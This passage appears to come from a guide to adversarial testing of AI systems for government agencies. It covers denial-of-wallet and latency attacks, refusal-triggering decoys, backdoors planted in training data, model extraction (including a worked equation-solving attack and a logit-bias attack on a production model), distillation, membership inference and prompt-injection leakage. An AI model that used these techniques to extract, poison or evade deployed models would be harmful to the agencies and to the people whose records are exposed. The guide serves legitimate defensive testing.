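Attacks that run up the victim's bill are known as "denial of wallet", and *Persistent Billable State* (2026) examines them in agents that use tools. Kumar and colleagues give the price of one expensive model, GPT-5.5 Pro, as $270 per million output tokens. At that price, a decoy that adds 20,000 tokens costs $5.40 each time the model reads it, and 1,000 reads cost $5,400. If the agency has a fixed monthly budget and the service stops when it runs out, an attacker can cause an outage without slowing the service. Testers should find out what happens at the spending limit and who can raise it outside working hours.

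A model can also fail by refusing legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no sign that the agency thought anyone had caused this maliciously. But an opponent could try to cause such refusals. For example, a suspect might paste a paragraph about making nerve agents into every file, hoping that the model police use to sort files will refuse to read them. Testers can add such paragraphs to legitimate documents and count the refusals. They should also count refusals on unaltered documents, since files from a terrorism case may well discuss bombs.

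An attacker can plant some of these failures in advance by poisoning the training data. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* cites an attack that made a language model generate text endlessly whenever a trigger appeared. It worked every time with less than 1% of the data poisoned, and it survived later safety training. Testers searching for backdoors should therefore record the length of answers as well as their content.

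### A queue under attack

Suppose an agency's analysts share a translation model. Requests arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ a second, and the system can process $\mu$ a second. If requests arrive at random, processing times vary randomly around their average (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and the system takes one request at a time in order, the average time from sending a request to getting the answer is

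$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

With 6 requests arriving a second and a capacity of 10 a second, the average response time is 1/(10 − 6), or 0.25 seconds. If an attack cuts capacity by 30%, to 7, the average rises to 1 second, four times as long. At a capacity of 6 or below, the queue grows without limit and the formula no longer applies.

The same example shows why expensive requests are so useful to an attacker. At a capacity of 10, an ordinary request takes 0.1 seconds of processing, so the analysts keep the system busy 60% of the time. To use up the other 40%, a flood would need 4 extra ordinary requests a second, or 14,400 an hour. If each malicious request takes 46 times as long as an ordinary one, or 4.6 seconds, the attacker needs only one every 11.5 seconds, or about 313 an hour. A limit on requests per user might never notice that. (The 46 comes from Kumar and colleagues' token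 counts, and processing time only roughly follows tokens.)

Real systems process many requests at once, so testers should measure the delays instead of relying on the formula. They need to send ordinary requests alongside the attack, because the attack mainly harms other users. The limits below are examples for the translation service.

| Measure | How testers get it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Response time at the 99th percentile | Time every ordinary request during the attack and find the time that 99% of them beat | 5 seconds |
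| Throughput | Raise the load until the queue starts to grow | At least 7 ordinary requests a second |
| Cost per request | Record tokens, computing time and price for each request, including tool calls | No request above 20 times the usual cost |
| Wrongful refusals | Send requests that staff have already judged legitimate | 1% |
| Recovery time | Time how long the service takes to return to normal after the attack stops | No longer than the attack lasted |

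Average response time can hide serious delays. If 980 of 1,000 requests take 1 second and the other 20 take 60 seconds, the average is 2.2 seconds, but the 99th percentile is 60 seconds. An analyst who sends 50 requests a day would encounter one of these delays a day, on average.

Recovery takes time because requests pile up during an attack. Suppose a system receives 6 requests a second, and an attack cuts its capacity from 10 a second to 2 for half an hour. By the end, 7,200 requests are waiting. With capacity back at 10 and new requests still arriving, the system clears the backlog at 4 a second, which takes another half hour. Discarding old requests would speed this up, but is acceptable only if nobody still needs them.

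Testers should repeat the attack with the defences switched on. Time limits and token caps protect other users, but they can cut off legitimate requests that are hard. *ReasoningBomb* suggests keeping a record of prompts that have caused long reasoning so the system can recognise similar ones. That should work better against an attacker who reuses a few patterns than against one who keeps inventing new ones. Kumar and colleagues found that existing defences against their decoys were largely ineffective or reduced the model's performance.

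Testers should also check what happens when the system abandons a request. If the police sorter times out on a file and marks it irrelevant by default, a suspect can hide evidence by making it slow to process. The file should go to a detective instead.

### Dependence on the supplier

A clause against outside control of AI systems in the White House's NSPM-11 memorandum gives availability a second meaning. The clause rules out even "the capability" to disable, degrade or secretly change a system, so a supplier's good record or friendly relationship with the agency doesn't satisfy it. If a model runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier nearly always has the capability to switch it off, even if a contract forbids doing so.

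The memorandum names no company, but President Trump signed it during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that probably influenced this clause. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first and that existing law didn't yet adequately address the second. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

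The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. One of its officials said Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to the bans. Anthropic replied that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems, and had no technical means of enforcing the bans there. The Pentagon then focused on a narrower risk, that a future version might arrive already poisoned.

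The courts have disagreed. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding no basis for suspecting sabotage and holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court probably would.

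The risk of a shutdown depends largely on where the model runs, which an agency can check. The risk of a bad update is harder to rule out. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, but an acceptance test can miss a well-made backdoor from any supplier. The government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models.

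Agencies also lost access to Claude for a reason the clause doesn't cover. On 27 February, the president ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon had up to six months to switch. An agency's plan for losing a model should include losing it within a day for reasons unrelated to its performance.

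### Exercises before adoption

A disconnection exercise tests whether a system works without its supplier. Testers block every connection to the supplier on an isolated copy of the system, then run a normal day's work. Software that seems independent may still need to check a licence, log in through the supplier's server or send text to an outside filter. Some of these checks happen only once a month, so testers should also move the system's clock past the expiry date of each licence and certificate. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the exercise can only show how quickly staff notice the loss and what they do next.

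They will often then switch to a second model. The memorandum calls for agencies to buy from several suppliers, but two models in the same data centre can still fail together. The fallback also needs enough capacity. If the translation service's fallback can process only 5 requests a second, its queue will grow from the first minute, and the agency will have to decide in advance whose requests can wait. Instructions written for one model may work badly on another, so testers should run the agency's real tasks on both.

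The fallback also needs its own tests for evasion and prompt injection. Otherwise, an attacker who can't fool the main model could disable it and attack the weaker fallback. At least one exercise should be unannounced, because switching to the fallback may take an hour for whoever is on duty, even if the engineer who designed the process can do it in two minutes.

An agency that holds the model's weights can detect unannounced changes by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the approved one each time the system starts. It can check the system prompt, filters and settings the same way. If the supplier holds the weights, the agency can only compare the model's behaviour over time. The weekly set of attack inputs can reveal some changes, but the agency should add ordinary tasks and borderline requests that the model ought to accept, and measure speed and answer length.

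Small differences from week to week mean little because a model's answers vary. But if the model refuses 10 of 500 requests one week and 30 of the same 500 the next, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the agency should ask the supplier what changed. The agency should keep the requests secret and replace some of them regularly, so that nobody can tune a new version to pass the test.

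## Testing for model extraction

A model keeps working normally while someone extracts it, so its users have nothing to notice. The attacker's queries can look like anyone else's.

Attackers extract models for different reasons. A competitor wants a copy that does the same job well, even if it makes different mistakes. Some attackers want the exact parameters, which are usually much harder to get. Others only want to learn enough to prepare another attack, such as evading the model or recovering records from its training data.

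Security agencies should worry most about model extraction as preparation for evasion. Suppose a border agency uses a model to score cargo declarations for the risk of smuggling. With even a rough copy of the model, a smuggler can test thousands of false declarations in private and submit only the one most likely to pass. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which copies that agreed with the original only about 80% of the time were good enough for evasion. An agency could therefore be at risk even if its supplier is right that nobody can rebuild the model exactly.

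### Fifty-one queries

The simplest case is a logistic model. Suppose the border agency's model takes 50 facts about a shipment, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{50}x_{50} + b)}}$$

The attacker doesn't know the 50 weights or the constant. But if the model returns the full probability, the attacker can undo the last step:

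$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{50}x_{50} + b$$

Each answer gives one linear equation, so 51 queries are enough to find the 51 unknowns, as long as no equation follows from the others. The easiest way is to start with a declaration whose inputs are all zero. If it scores 0.10, $b$ is ln(0.10/0.90), or −2.20. The attacker then sets one input to 1, perhaps the one for a new exporter. If the score rises to 0.25, the total is −1.10, so that input's weight is 1.10. Another 49 queries give the remaining weights.

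Tramèr and colleagues extracted a range of logistic models this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. The amount of training data made no difference, so a model built from years of case records is no harder to copy than one built from less data. The algebra still works, although the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves and the commercial services they used have changed since 2016.

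According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, equation-solving attacks require the attacker to know the model's architecture. Keeping the architecture secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker can collect one set of the model's answers and try several likely architectures on it.

### Giving away less

Rounding the probability makes the equations less exact. With two decimal places, a reported 0.10 could be anything from 0.095 to 0.105, and the new exporter's weight could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.18. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still worked much better than an attack that used only labels.

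If the model returns only "inspect" or "clear", each answer shows which side of the threshold a declaration falls on. The attacker can vary one input until the answer flips, and ten queries narrow the flipping point to about a thousandth of the input's range. The most precise attack of this type needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. At that ratio, extracting the border model would take about 2,550 queries, or 26 days instead of one for someone limited to 100 declarations a day. Another method needs fewer queries because it sends the inputs for which the unfinished copy's predictions are least certain. It reached over 99% agreement with 827 queries on average.

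Returning only labels also makes delay useful as a defence. An attacker can send all 51 queries for the equations in one batch, but when searching for the threshold, the attacker needs earlier answers to choose the next query. If the agency released its decisions once a day, each round of the search would take a day.

Neural networks take more queries to copy. Tramèr and colleagues copied one with 2,225 parameters almost perfectly, using the probabilities it returned for 11,125 queries. When small networks returned only labels, it took 108,200 queries on average to make a copy that agreed with the original 99.2% of the time. Networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for this approach, so attackers train a new model on the target's answers and accept an approximate copy.

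### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered exact information from models behind a commercial interface. Their target was the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token it could produce next:

$$z = W \, g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the list of internal numbers, $W$ is the last layer's weights, and $z$ is the list of scores. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, $W$ turns 4,096 internal numbers into 32,000 scores, so every list of scores is a combination of the same 4,096 patterns. If an attacker collects the scores for many prompts, the first 4,096 lists each add something new, and every later list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can find the model's width by counting the lists that add something new, and can then calculate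 the layer itself, except for a scrambling that can't be undone from the scores.

No commercial interface showed all the scores. OpenAI's interface showed log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it let users boost any tokens they chose. The researchers could boost four tokens into the top five, compare them with the model's usual first choice, and subtract the boost. Repeating this with other tokens gave them the full list of scores.

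"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that, with OpenAI's permission, extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The attack also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $200 and $800. The researchers didn't extract the last layers of those two models, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

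Carlini and colleagues obtained only the last layer. In the LLaMA model, that layer has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. They saw no obvious way to extract more, and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. An agency might be slightly more concerned, because knowing the width could help an opponent work out which public model an assistant is built on and then practise attacks on a downloaded copy.

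OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest several defenses, including removing the boost, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, or refusing queries that combine it with probabilities. An agency that builds its own interface can similarly list every setting users can reach and remove those they don't need.

### Distillation on a large scale

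Developers often use distillation, training one model on another's answers, to make cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported distillation campaigns and blamed three laboratories for them (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026), which it described as the largest known attack of its kind on the company (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). By September, it had disclosed a campaign about five times that size (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Lawfare gives Google's figure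 for an attack on Gemini, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI.

| Reported in 2026 | Model attacked | Accused | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| February | Gemini | Not given | 100,000 | Not given |
| June | Claude | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
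| September | Claude | Alibaba, in one campaign | 151 million | Not given |
| September | OpenAI's reasoning models | People working for Moonshot AI, for part of it | 16,000 over two days | 4,000, later 15,000 |

These are the companies' own counts, and they don't show how much the rival models gained. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. A joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory from September 2026 supports the general accusation and calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy, but some of its details look careless. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

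The White House probably named "malicious distillation attacks" in NSPM-11 because it sees them as a threat to America's lead in AI. It had already accused Chinese companies of such attacks in an April memo. However, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the distilled models' abilities may not last. Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to object to distillation, says that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that distillation undermines export controls on chips.

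These attacks differ from breaking in to steal a model's weights, which ordinary security testing covers. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators didn't compromise a database or break its encryption. Distillation and intrusion overlap when attackers use stolen login keys, as some attackers in Anthropic's September report did.

An agency that only buys a model may have more trouble with the supplier's defences against distillation than with distillation itself. The joint advisory recommends that AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Anthropic says the usual signs are huge volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts. An agency that sorts 50,000 documents a day with one prompt would show both signs, and might get worse answers without knowing why. Altering the agency's responses without telling it would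 be hard to reconcile with NSPM-11's clause against changing a system without the government's knowledge. The agency should ask for a written exemption for its accounts, and cover any extraction test in the same agreement.

### Running the test

Suppose the border agency replaces its logistic model with a neural network and lets freight companies check draft declarations online. The testers need to find out how closely a smuggler could copy the model and what the smuggler could do with the copy. They can know the type of network but not its weights, because a smuggler would have to copy the model without them.

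Twenty front companies that each check 50 drafts a day could send 90,000 queries in 90 days, so the test should allow that many. The testers should save their copy after 1,000, 10,000 and 90,000 queries to show how much a stricter limit would help. They should also repeat the attack with the model returning full probabilities, rounded probabilities and only labels. If the copy is much worse without probabilities, and honest freight companies don't need them, the agency can make copying harder by returning only labels.

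Agreement is the share of inputs for which the copy and the original give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on both realistic and random inputs, since a copy can match the original well on realistic inputs and less well on random ones. The border agency should also measure it separately on declarations that the original flags. If the original clears 95% of cargo, a useless copy that clears everything will agree with it 95% of the time.

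The testers next use the copy to try to evade the original. They write 200 smuggling declarations that the original flags, alter each one until the copy clears it, and submit it to the original once. Suppose 120 get through. The testers then repeat this with a substitute model built from public trade data without querying the original. If 110 get through that way, extraction helped very little, and the agency should spend its money on making the model harder to evade. If only 20 get through, access to the original's answers makes evasion much easier.

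The staff who monitor the system shouldn't know when the test will happen. Testers can send the queries from one account first, then spread them over 20. Limits on each account may do little against a patient attacker, since the 4,000 users in OpenAI's case sent an average of four prompts each over the two days. That campaign began on 1 July, and OpenAI didn't fully stop it until 28 July. Testers should report how good the copy was when the first alert came, because an alert after 40,000 queries is too late if 10,000 were enough. They should also count false alarms, since honest companies send many similar declarations. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often get around proposed detection methods.

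### When to skip it

Testing for model extraction is pointless if the weights are public, if no opponent can query the model, or if an opponent can buy the same model.

Fine-tuning a public model on secret data can make the test necessary again. Suppose the police unit trains its downloaded sorter on case files and gives another force a login. The sorter now differs from the public version, and someone at the other force could try to extract what the unit added.

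The public part can even make the attack easier. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted a private last layer from a model whose other layers were public. If the unit trained only a new last layer, an attacker could run the public layers independently to compute its inputs. With 768 inputs and two possible labels, the new layer would be a logistic model, and an attacker could recover it with 769 suitable queries if the sorter returned full probabilities. This shortcut wouldn't work if the training changed every layer.

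The testers should compare their copy with the original public model as well as with the sorter. If the public model already matches the sorter on 90% of documents, a copy that matches it on 91% has captured very little of what the unit added.

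## Testing for membership inference and data leakage

Suppose a police force trains a watchlist model on its case files and lets other forces query it. A corrupt officer in another force enters a friend's details, and the model's unusual confidence suggests that the friend's record was in the training data. Without seeing the file, the officer can warn the friend that the police have probably investigated him. If the training data included informants' reports, the same method could reveal a source.

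The attacker needs a candidate record to check, which is easy to produce if the record is a form with an age, an address and a list of convictions, but harder if it is a page of prose, because small changes in wording matter. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, replaced a single token in training texts with a random one. A threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of texts from outside the training data as training data flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts. This sensitivity to wording gives an informant some protection against current attacks, but it also means a test using the exact wording doesn't show whether the model leaks the same fact in other words.

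### Why training records stand out

Training reduces a model's loss (its error) on each training record, so the model is usually more confident about those records than about new ones. The simplest attack classifies any record with a loss below a fixed threshold as part of the training data.

A model can have a much higher loss on new data than on its training data even when its accuracy on both is high. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026), one image classifier correctly labelled 99.9% of its training images and 93.6% of new ones, but its average loss was 71 times higher on the new ones. Comparing the two losses takes minutes, and Jebreel and Sánchez found that their ratio closely tracked the success of an attack that needs much more computation.

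A fixed threshold works badly because some records are easy for any model. A routine burglary report may have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a strange case may have a fairly high loss even if it did. The likelihood-ratio attack, from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, allows for this by estimating how a model would behave on the same record in both situations:

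1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains many "shadow models" on random halves of it, so that half of the models train on the candidate record and half don't.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the confidence $p$ it gives to the record's correct answer and converts it to $\phi = \ln(p/(1-p))$. These values roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw losses don't.
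3. The attacker fits one curve to the models that trained on the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and another to the models that didn't.
4. The attacker queries the real model and divides the height of the first curve at its value of $\phi$ by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

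5. If $\Lambda$ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the curves have means of 4 and 1, which correspond to confidences of 98% and 73%, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the real model is 97% confident, $\phi$ is 3.48 and $\Lambda$ is about 19, so that confidence is about 19 times as likely if the model trained on the record as if it didn't.

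Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their tests. A small image model took six minutes to train, so training 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. The same set can serve for every candidate record. An agency testing its own model already has the data and the training recipe, which most attackers would have to approximate.

### Counting only confident guesses

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a membership inference attack. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. But only the first could reveal with certainty that an informant's record was in the training data.

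Testers report the share of training records an attack flags (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags very few other records (a low false-positive rate). Carlini and colleagues found that the simple loss attack was about 60% accurate on a standard image model but identified none of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The likelihood-ratio attack was only slightly more accurate, at 63.8%, but identified 8.4% of the training images at the same false-positive rate.

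How far an attacker can trust a positive result also depends on $\pi$, the share of candidates who really were in the training data:

$$\text{share of positive results that are right} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and someone runs it on 100,000 candidates.

| Candidates in the training data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive results that are right |
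|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (half) | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 (one in 100) | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 (one in 10,000) | 1 | 100 | 1% |

A low base rate protects people from an attacker who is searching a whole city, but it does much less for someone already under suspicion. A gang that is sure one of two people informed on it starts from the top row. Some gangs would also act on a 50% chance, and a wrong result could get an innocent person killed.

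Real attackers also can't set the threshold by looking at the target's own training records. Jebreel and Sánchez set it from shadow models instead and attacked an image classifier they had trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting. On average, 90.9% of positive results were right if one candidate in ten was a member, and 66.5% if one in 100 was. The precautions cut the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a pretrained model cut it to 0.5% and made the classifier more accurate.

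The records flagged at very low false-positive rates also changed a lot when Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the training. An agency that runs the attack once and deletes the records it flags shouldn't assume that the rest are safe.

### The dispute over language models

Researchers disagree about whether membership inference works on large language models, partly because many early tests were unfair. Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. On text other than computer code, the AUC stayed below 0.6, where 0.5 is random guessing. The training sets were huge and the models had seen most texts about once, so no single text affected them much. The attacks also had to distinguish between texts that overlapped. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared somewhere inside it.

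Other studies had reported much better results, but many compared old texts from the training data with texts written after the model's release. When Duan and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia, their best AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796. An attack can score well on such a test just by detecting newer vocabulary. *SoK* (2024) found strong differences of this kind in all six datasets it examined, using a classifier that counted words and never queried a model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fairer comparison between texts used shortly before and shortly after a fixed point in a model's training.

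The early attacks might also have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to run the likelihood-ratio attack properly. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained in the usual way. Repeating the training data made more difference than model size. When one model went through its training data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

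Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *OLMo-Detect* in October, using newer attacks and larger models. They matched training texts with outside texts of similar date, quality and vocabulary, then ran 18 attacks on models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68. Two attacks reached it, including one of the simplest, which compares a text's loss with how well the text compresses. Deliberately mismatching the texts changed some scores by up to 0.42, more than the 0.18 gap between random guessing and the best average score.

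Fine-tuning is much riskier because the dataset is small and the model usually trains on it several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with its original version. The attack looks only at tokens the fine-tuned model predicts incorrectly and checks whether fine-tuning still raised the correct token's probability. On a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 news texts, it identified 98.1% of those texts as training data, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even if only one in 100 candidate texts had been in the training data, about 91% of the texts it flagged would be correct identifications.

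The same attack caught only 4.3% when the researchers used LoRA, a method that needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA may not be a reliable defence, since they tried only one setting and the protection was weaker in larger models. Attacks are also improving. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise the traces of fine-tuning. On models not used to train it, the classifier caught an average of 17.1% of training texts at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 6.1% for the earlier attack.

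So an agency has good reason to worry that someone will identify case files it adds to a large model's training data, but little reason to worry about a single web page in the original data. The police unit's sorter would be especially exposed, because an attacker can download the original version and compare it with the unit's copy. The attacker would also need the copy's token probabilities, which the unit's interface doesn't have to show.

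### When the text itself leaks

Unlike membership inference, other attacks can reveal what a record contained. An attacker can guess a missing detail of a partly known record, get a language model to repeat training text word for word, or ask an assistant about a file it retrieves from a database.

| Leak | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
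| Membership inference | A candidate record | Whether it was in the training data | Less overfitting; differential privacy |
| Training-data extraction | Often the opening words of a text | The rest of the text | Removing duplicates; differential privacy; to some extent, output filters |
| Leakage through retrieval | A question | What a stored file says | Access controls |

In the standard extraction test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a known training text and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Commercial safeguards don't reliably prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered copyrighted text from four commercial models, although the amount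 varied widely between models and books. Famous books probably appear many times in training data, so this is weak evidence about whether a model would leak a report that appears only once.

Testers can also mistake a good guess for memorization. A model that completes "the suspect was arrested on suspicion of" with a common offence may be repeating a case file from its training data or just predicting common police wording. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the same test on comparable texts that can't have been in the training data. One model completed 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data with the right ten tokens, but also 1.84% of the comparison passages, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were probably false. The paper suggests comparing older articles with newer ones, but differences in date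 could then distort the results again. A police unit could instead use case files from the same months that were held out of training.

The number of comparison texts limits how strong a claim the testers can make. If a suspected extraction scores higher than all $N$ comparison texts, the testers can support a false-positive rate of $1/(N+1)$, so they need at least 999 texts to support a rate of 0.1%. A failed extraction doesn't show that the text wasn't in the training data.

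Good results on a membership inference test don't imply good results on a data leakage test, or vice versa. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. They estimated that even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Leakage through retrieval needs a different test, because the secret is in a database rather than the model's weights. The system should check the user's permissions before it fetches a file. Telling the model to keep the file secret is not enough, because prompt injection can override that instruction. Testers can plant a file that contains a unique made-up name and let only one account read it. They can then use a second account to ask about the file directly, request summaries of related files and try injected instructions. If the name appears even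 once in the responses, the access controls have failed. Testers should repeat the test after withdrawing the first account's permission, because old copies may remain in a cache or chat history.

### A guarantee and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. In the usual method, the training algorithm caps each record's influence on every update to the weights and then adds random noise. Two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, describe the guarantee. If some result has probability $P$ when a record is absent from the training data, its probability when the record is present is at most $e^{\varepsilon}P + \delta$, and the same holds in reverse.

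An attacker's conclusion that "this record was in the training data" is one such result. Its probability is the false-positive rate if the record was absent and the true-positive rate if it was present, so

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack on that record can have a true-positive rate above 0.27%. At that limit, a positive result would raise a 1% suspicion to 2.7%, and a 50% suspicion to 73%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which has no effect because a true-positive rate can't exceed 100%. A supplier who advertises "differential privacy" without giving $\varepsilon$ therefore reveals very little about how well the records are protected.

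The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each report is a record and an informant appears in 40 of them, the guarantee for that person has 40 times the $\varepsilon$. The agency should ask for protection per person, which takes more noise.

Jebreel and Sánchez say that accuracy inevitably falls and that the extra computation is substantial, and they consider only an $\varepsilon$ of 1 or less meaningful. Accuracy is likely to fall most on rare cases, because hiding the influence of single records makes it harder to learn a pattern that appears in only a few of them. A watchlist model may exist mainly to find such patterns. The agency can measure the loss by training the model with and without the noise and comparing accuracy on rare cases as well as overall. Ordinary precautions against overfitting reduce accuracy less and need much less computation, but they don't guarantee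 any protection against leakage.

### Auditing with planted records

Testers can check a privacy claim by planting invented records, often called canaries, in the training data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) replaced some examples in a fine-tuning set with canaries, repeated each canary a fixed number of times, and trained models with and without differential privacy.

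A police unit could invent 2,000 informants' reports and choose 1,000 at random to include. Random choice avoids the problem that spoiled the early tests of language models, because the included and excluded reports differ only by chance. Suppose a membership inference attack then flags 150 of the included reports and 10 of the others, a true-positive rate of 15% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Rearranging the bound gives

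$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}} = \ln\frac{0.15}{0.01} \approx 2.7$$

This calculation ignores $\delta$, which is tiny here. A proper audit would report a somewhat lower figure to allow for chance, but a supplier who had promised an $\varepsilon$ of 1 would still need to explain the discrepancy.

The audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't prove one, because a better attack or better canaries might reveal more leakage. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), canaries optimised for detection gave higher estimates of $\varepsilon$ than random or mislabelled images, although the advantage was less consistent when the true limit on $\varepsilon$ was 1.

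Canaries shouldn't stay in a model that police will use, since the model might present invented informants as real. The unit can plant canaries in a test copy and train the final model the same way without them. The audit then covers the training method, which the unit has to keep unchanged.

### Testing the agency's own fine-tuning

An agency that fine-tunes a model can run every test described here, because it knows which records it used. Suppose the police unit wants to fine-tune its sorter on 20,000 case documents. It could first train a test copy on half of them, chosen at random by case. Splitting by document would put papers from the same case in both halves, and their shared text would make it harder to compare the model's behavior on training and held-out documents. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 held-out documents would produce ten false alarms, while 1,000 would produce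 only one, which is too few to measure the rate reliably.

The testers should run the strongest attacks with access to full token probabilities, then repeat them with only the output that real users will see. They should report results for informants' files separately, because unusual records can be much more exposed than average. They should also run the extraction test on names, addresses and other details that would do harm on their own if leaked.

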